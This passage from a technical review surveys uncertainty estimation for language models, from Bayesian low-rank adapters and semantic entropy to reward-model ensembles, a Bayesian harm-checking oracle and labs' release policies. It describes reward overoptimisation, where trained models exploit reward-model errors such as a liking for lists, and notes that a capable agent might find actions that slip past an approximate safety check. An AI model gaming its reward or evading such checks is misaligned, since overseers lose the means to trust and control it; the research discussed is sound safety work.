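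*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the spread during fine-tuning, using an adapted form of Bayes by Backprop. Each entry of $A$ gets a mean and a standard deviation. $B$ keeps single values because it starts at zero so that the adapter changes nothing at first, and noise in $B$ would disturb the pretrained network from the start. The entries of $A$ vary independently, but multiplying by $B$ mixes them, so the weights of the full matrix vary together, which avoids part of the weakness of independent Gaussians.

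Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions in elementary science, then tested it on those questions and on less familiar ones. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error.

| Test questions | Ordinary adapter | Ensemble of three | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 81.5%, 0.126 | 81.4%, 0.133 or 0.153 | 82.1%, 0.087 | 81.5%, 0.038 |
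| Other school science, easier | 75.1%, 0.165 | 75.2%, 0.064 | 74.9%, 0.085 | 76.4%, 0.055 |
| Other school science, harder | 66.2%, 0.222 | 67.3%, 0.076 | 69.1%, 0.058 | 67.7%, 0.096 |
| College chemistry | 40.6%, 0.217 | 43.8%, 0.120 | 44.1%, 0.108 | 44.8%, 0.098 |
| College physics | 28.8%, 0.296 | 30.6%, 0.175 | 31.6%, 0.139 | 31.6%, 0.183 |

The paper gives two different values for the ensemble's calibration on familiar questions. BLoB had a large advantage on those questions, but under shift the three alternatives to the ordinary adapter had similar results. In physics, all of them were little better than guessing among four options, and BLoB was less well calibrated than the ensemble. Laplace-LoRA could also fail badly on familiar data. After fine-tuning on the easier school questions, it had an accuracy of 80.1% and a calibration error of 0.333, compared with 85.7% and 0.131 for the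 ordinary adapter.

Later methods mostly reduce the number of random quantities or change where they enter the model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb et al., 2025) introduces ScalaBL, which draws one random number per rank in each adapted layer and adds about 1,000 parameters to the whole model. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren et al., 2026) describes a method that switches off whole ranks at random, much as dropout does with units. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a lower calibration error than BLoB on six of seven test sets, using four samples instead of ten.

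*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a finished adapter and searches for the highest noise level that worsens its predictions only slightly. One implementation lets the average training loss rise by at most 0.3%. Duplicating every training example would not change that average, so the noise level would also stay the same, as Osband and colleagues showed for dropout.

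*BaRA* (2026) varies the adapter's rank with the context, and *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) varies the noise with the input. Coscia and colleagues used BaLoRA to predict the band gap, an electronic property, of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. Its uncertainty estimates correlated more strongly with the error than the disagreement among an ensemble of trained adapters did.

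### One constant does almost as well

The BLoB results left out temperature scaling, which adjusts a single constant. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) included it in their comparison of Qwen3 models in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They fine-tuned the models on the same elementary science questions and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Each table cell gives the calibration error on familiar questions, followed by the average error across the other five subjects, calculated from their results.

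| Method | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.056, 0.218 | 0.046, 0.208 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033, 0.126 | 0.031, 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.057, 0.192 | 0.023, 0.128 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.071, 0.114 | 0.152, 0.144 |
| BLoB | 0.033, 0.149 | 0.025, 0.171 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026, 0.141 | 0.018, 0.128 |
| Training-free noise | 0.041, 0.168 | 0.027, 0.152 |

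Under distribution shift, temperature scaling performed best on the larger model and second best, after Laplace-LoRA, on the smaller one. It requires labelled validation examples but only one pass through the network per prediction, compared with ten for the sampling methods. Laplace-LoRA used far more memory than the other methods, and the gap grew with model size.

This comparison only partly shows whether Bayesian adapters would improve a gate. Temperature scaling corrects the scale of the probabilities, but on questions with two options it cannot change which answers have the lowest confidence. Bayesian adapters might still rank errors better. The benchmark measured accuracy, calibration and two overall scores for the probabilities, none of which isolates the ranking of errors.

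Bayesian adapters did help when data were scarce. With 160 training examples for a common-sense task, the 14-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.241 with an ordinary adapter and 0.119 with BLoB, though temperature scaling reached 0.124. With 10,234 examples, the errors were 0.047, 0.028 and 0.055 respectively. Bayesian adapters also did well in active learning, where the task was to identify the equation that produced a plotted curve. Training began with ten labels and added ten per round, which the Bayesian methods chose by BALD. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave better probabilities than the ordinary adapter. Since each method chose the examples and made the predictions, the gain may come more from better calibration on small datasets than from better choices of examples.

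### Variation among sampled answers

These tests used multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to give each option a probability. Wang and colleagues note that using BLoB for generated text needs further work. When a language model generates text, software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. This variation comes from a single setting of the weights, so it measures how spread out one model's predictions are and doesn't show how much plausible models differ.

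The wording also varies when the meaning does not. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, removes that part:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group $c$, and compute the entropy over groups:

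$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log_2 p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets ten differently worded answers. Six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. Counting each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits. Grouping answers with the same meaning gives the semantic entropy, which is 1.3 bits. If all ten answers had meant Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

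Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

If all ten answers to a question about Australia's capital meant Sydney, semantic entropy would be zero even though the answer is wrong. A model that learned a falsehood from its training text repeats it consistently, so drawing more samples does not expose the error. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch such systematic errors. A request to name any Australian city, by contrast, should produce high semantic entropy because many answers are correct, even when the model has the knowledge it needs. An operator who gates on semantic entropy would therefore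 pass the wrong capital and might block a correct city name.

### Attempts to isolate the epistemic part

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removes ambiguity from a question by having a model write several more precise versions of it and answer each one. If the model is confident in its answer to each version but the answers differ, the original question was ambiguous. Uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as epistemic. This reverses the usual entropy split, in which disagreement between ensemble members is the epistemic part, because the ensemble here is made up of questions instead of models.

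*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tests how easily a suggested answer changes a model's output. The method repeats a possible answer in the prompt and asks the question again. A model that has learned the subject well should keep nearly the same probabilities, even for a question with several right answers. If a wrong suggestion quickly becomes probable, the training data left the answer uncertain. The method measures the dependence between successive answers by their mutual information, which under the paper's assumptions gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

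A lower bound can be zero even when the true value is high. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood would keep its answer despite the suggestion, just as it would with a fact, so this method also misses consistent wrong answers. Finding them requires a model trained on different data, a reliable reference text or a person who knows the answer.

### Penalising disagreement in reinforcement learning

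Developers can also use uncertainty to steer how a language model changes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. As this training continues, the answers become less like those that people compared, and training increasingly favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. The predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, an effect called overoptimisation.

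Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models with different random seeds and subtracted their disagreement from the reward. If $R_i$ is the score from model $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average of $k$ models, the language model receives

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(R_i - \bar{R}\bigr)^2$$

Suppose one answer scores 2 with all five models, and another scores 5, 5, 5, 1 and 0. The second has the higher average, 3.2, but its variance is 4.96. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its reward drops to 0.72, below the first answer's 2. A simpler rule uses the lowest of the five scores, which also ranks the first answer higher.

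Human judgment is expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in its place to measure true quality, and trained the smaller ones on its preferences. In some tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the two cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved true quality by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation but did not always eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it without reducing performance.

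Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models are weaker when their members share the same pretraining. They pretrained language models from five random seeds and fine-tuned each into reward models with five more seeds. Reward models that were similarly accurate on comparisons like those in their training data gave quite different scores to the answers that reinforcement learning produced. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds worked better than a single reward model.

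Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem. In a test of helpfulness, all the reward models overvalued answers formatted as lists, so the language model learned to write lists. An answer that scores 4.5 with all five models receives no penalty for disagreement, however bad it is. Training also pushes the language model toward such answers, so a shared error that is rare in ordinary text can become common in the model's output.

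Later work reduced the compute that the ensembles needed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies Laplace-LoRA to a reward model and penalises variance in its scores. This reduced overoptimisation when choosing the best of many answers. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models into one. In the paper's tests, a language model trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. However, the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement left to penalise.

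### Choosing a model by its uncertainty

Organisations that keep many specialised models need to know which one suits new data. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) used epistemic uncertainty to make this choice in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*. They trained 17 Bayesian encoders on four kinds of signal: generator sounds, human motion, shaft torque and transformer oil temperature. Each encoder is a network that turns a stretch of a time series into a list of numbers.

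The system runs 192 unlabelled stretches of a new dataset through each encoder, using 40 samples of the encoder's weights. It measures how much the output varies between samples and divides this by the variation on the encoder's own training signal. A ratio above 1 means there is more uncertainty on the new dataset than on the training signal. The system selects the encoders with the lowest ratios, combines their outputs with the most weight on the lowest, and trains a small forecasting network on the result.

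Toure and colleagues compared this rule on seven new datasets with one that picks the encoders whose training data had the most similar statistics, such as the mean and spread. With three encoders each, the average squared forecast error was 0.398 for the uncertainty rule and 0.406 for the similarity rule. The main gain was in calibration. The uncertainty rule's 90% prediction intervals contained 89.0% of the outcomes, compared with 82.3% for the similarity rule, even though they were slightly narrower.

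The ratio worked better for a rough selection than for a precise ranking. Four encoders drawn at random from the eight least uncertain gave an error of 0.379, lower than the 0.390 for the four least uncertain. The four most uncertain gave 0.404, but four drawn from the whole collection gave 0.509, so forecast error did not rise steadily with uncertainty. The selection rules also weighted the encoders differently, which may explain part of the pattern.

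Uncertainty also did not rise steadily with distance from the training data. The table shows results for the encoder trained on generator sounds, with distance measured by the same statistics.

| New data | Distance | Uncertainty ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Generator sounds (its own data) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shaft torque at 45% power | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Weather | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Human motion | 1.87 | 0.78 |
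| Transformer oil temperature | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Shaft torque at 10% power | 3.70 | 2.98 |
| Shaft torque at 90% power | 30.5 | 3.04 |
| Electricity consumption | 420 | 2.76 |

Two unfamiliar signals gave less uncertainty than the encoder's own signal, and the ratio stopped rising beyond a distance of about 4. By contrast, the encoder trained on shaft torque had a ratio of 1,878 on electricity consumption, so using the same threshold for both encoders would make little sense.

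A ratio below 1 need not come from a fault in training. Toure and colleagues construct a small linear encoder whose output for an input is the product of two random weights, $a$ and $b$. The variance of such a product is

$$\mathrm{Var}(ab) = \bigl(\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathbb{E}[a]^2\bigr)\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathbb{E}[b]^2$$

Let $a$ have mean 1 and variance 1, and let it be independent of $b$. The training inputs use a weight $b$ with mean 2 and variance 4, so the variance of $ab$ is $2 \times 4 + 4 = 12$. The new inputs use a different $b$, with mean 1 and variance 1, so the variance is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. The standard deviation halves, even though the new inputs never occurred in training and are the same size as the old ones. The standard deviation depends on which weights an input activates, and unfamiliar inputs may not activate the uncertain ones.

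### A Bayesian bound on harm

Averaging over plausible models may underestimate the risk of an AI system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action before the system takes it. The check searches for a theory of the world that is still plausible given the data and predicts a high probability of harm, and it blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

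The guarantee rests on the fact that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to become very small. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. When the true theory generates the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior satisfies, at every moment,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D) \ge \delta\, P(\tau^*)$$

The theories above this threshold therefore include the true one, so the real probability of harm cannot exceed the highest probability that any of them predicts. This holds even when observations depend on one another, as they do when the system's actions affect its later observations. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory, which allows a tighter bound.

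Suppose there are 100 theories with equal priors and $\delta$ is 5%. The threshold is $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. One theory has a posterior of 0.99 and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm from an action. Another has a posterior of 0.002 and predicts a 40% chance. The rest predict no harm. The average is about 0.2%, so a gate that used the average with a limit of 1% would allow the action. The cautious bound is 40%, so the check blocks it.

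The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. The guarantee can fail if all the theories share an error, just as an ensemble can fail when its members share one. Someone also has to define harm precisely enough for a theory to assign it a probability, and to choose the threshold without knowing $P(\tau^*)$. A low threshold keeps many strange theories, and a check based on the most alarming of them may block almost everything useful.

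Computing the bound is harder still. For a neural network, each theory would be a setting of millions or billions of weights, and the check has to find the rare settings that are both plausible and alarming. Random sampling from an exact posterior would produce the 40% theory in the example once in every 500 draws on average, so an ensemble of five would almost certainly miss it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks to approximate the posterior and to search it, but an approximation can miss dangerous theories, and a capable agent might find the actions for which it misses them. They present the practical version as an open problem.

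### Evidence behind releases

The leading laboratories base release decisions on tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and set levels at which the company must have stronger protections. None of the three requires an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from Bayesian deep learning, such as a posterior over weights or an ensemble.

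System cards for new models report automated tests, attempts by experts to elicit harmful behaviour, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. The companies handle uncertainty in these results with judgment and safety margins. Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

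A precaution of this kind responds to limited knowledge of what a model could do across all the ways people might use it, including ways that no tester has tried. A release decision depends on this, whereas the estimates from ensembles and adapters concern whether a model's answer to one input is right. Five copies of a model could agree on every test question and all have the same untested capability. Narrower updates, such as a new adapter that sorts customers' questions, more closely resemble the conditions where uncertainty estimates have worked, but even for these updates SHIFT-JEV bases its decision on measured accuracy.
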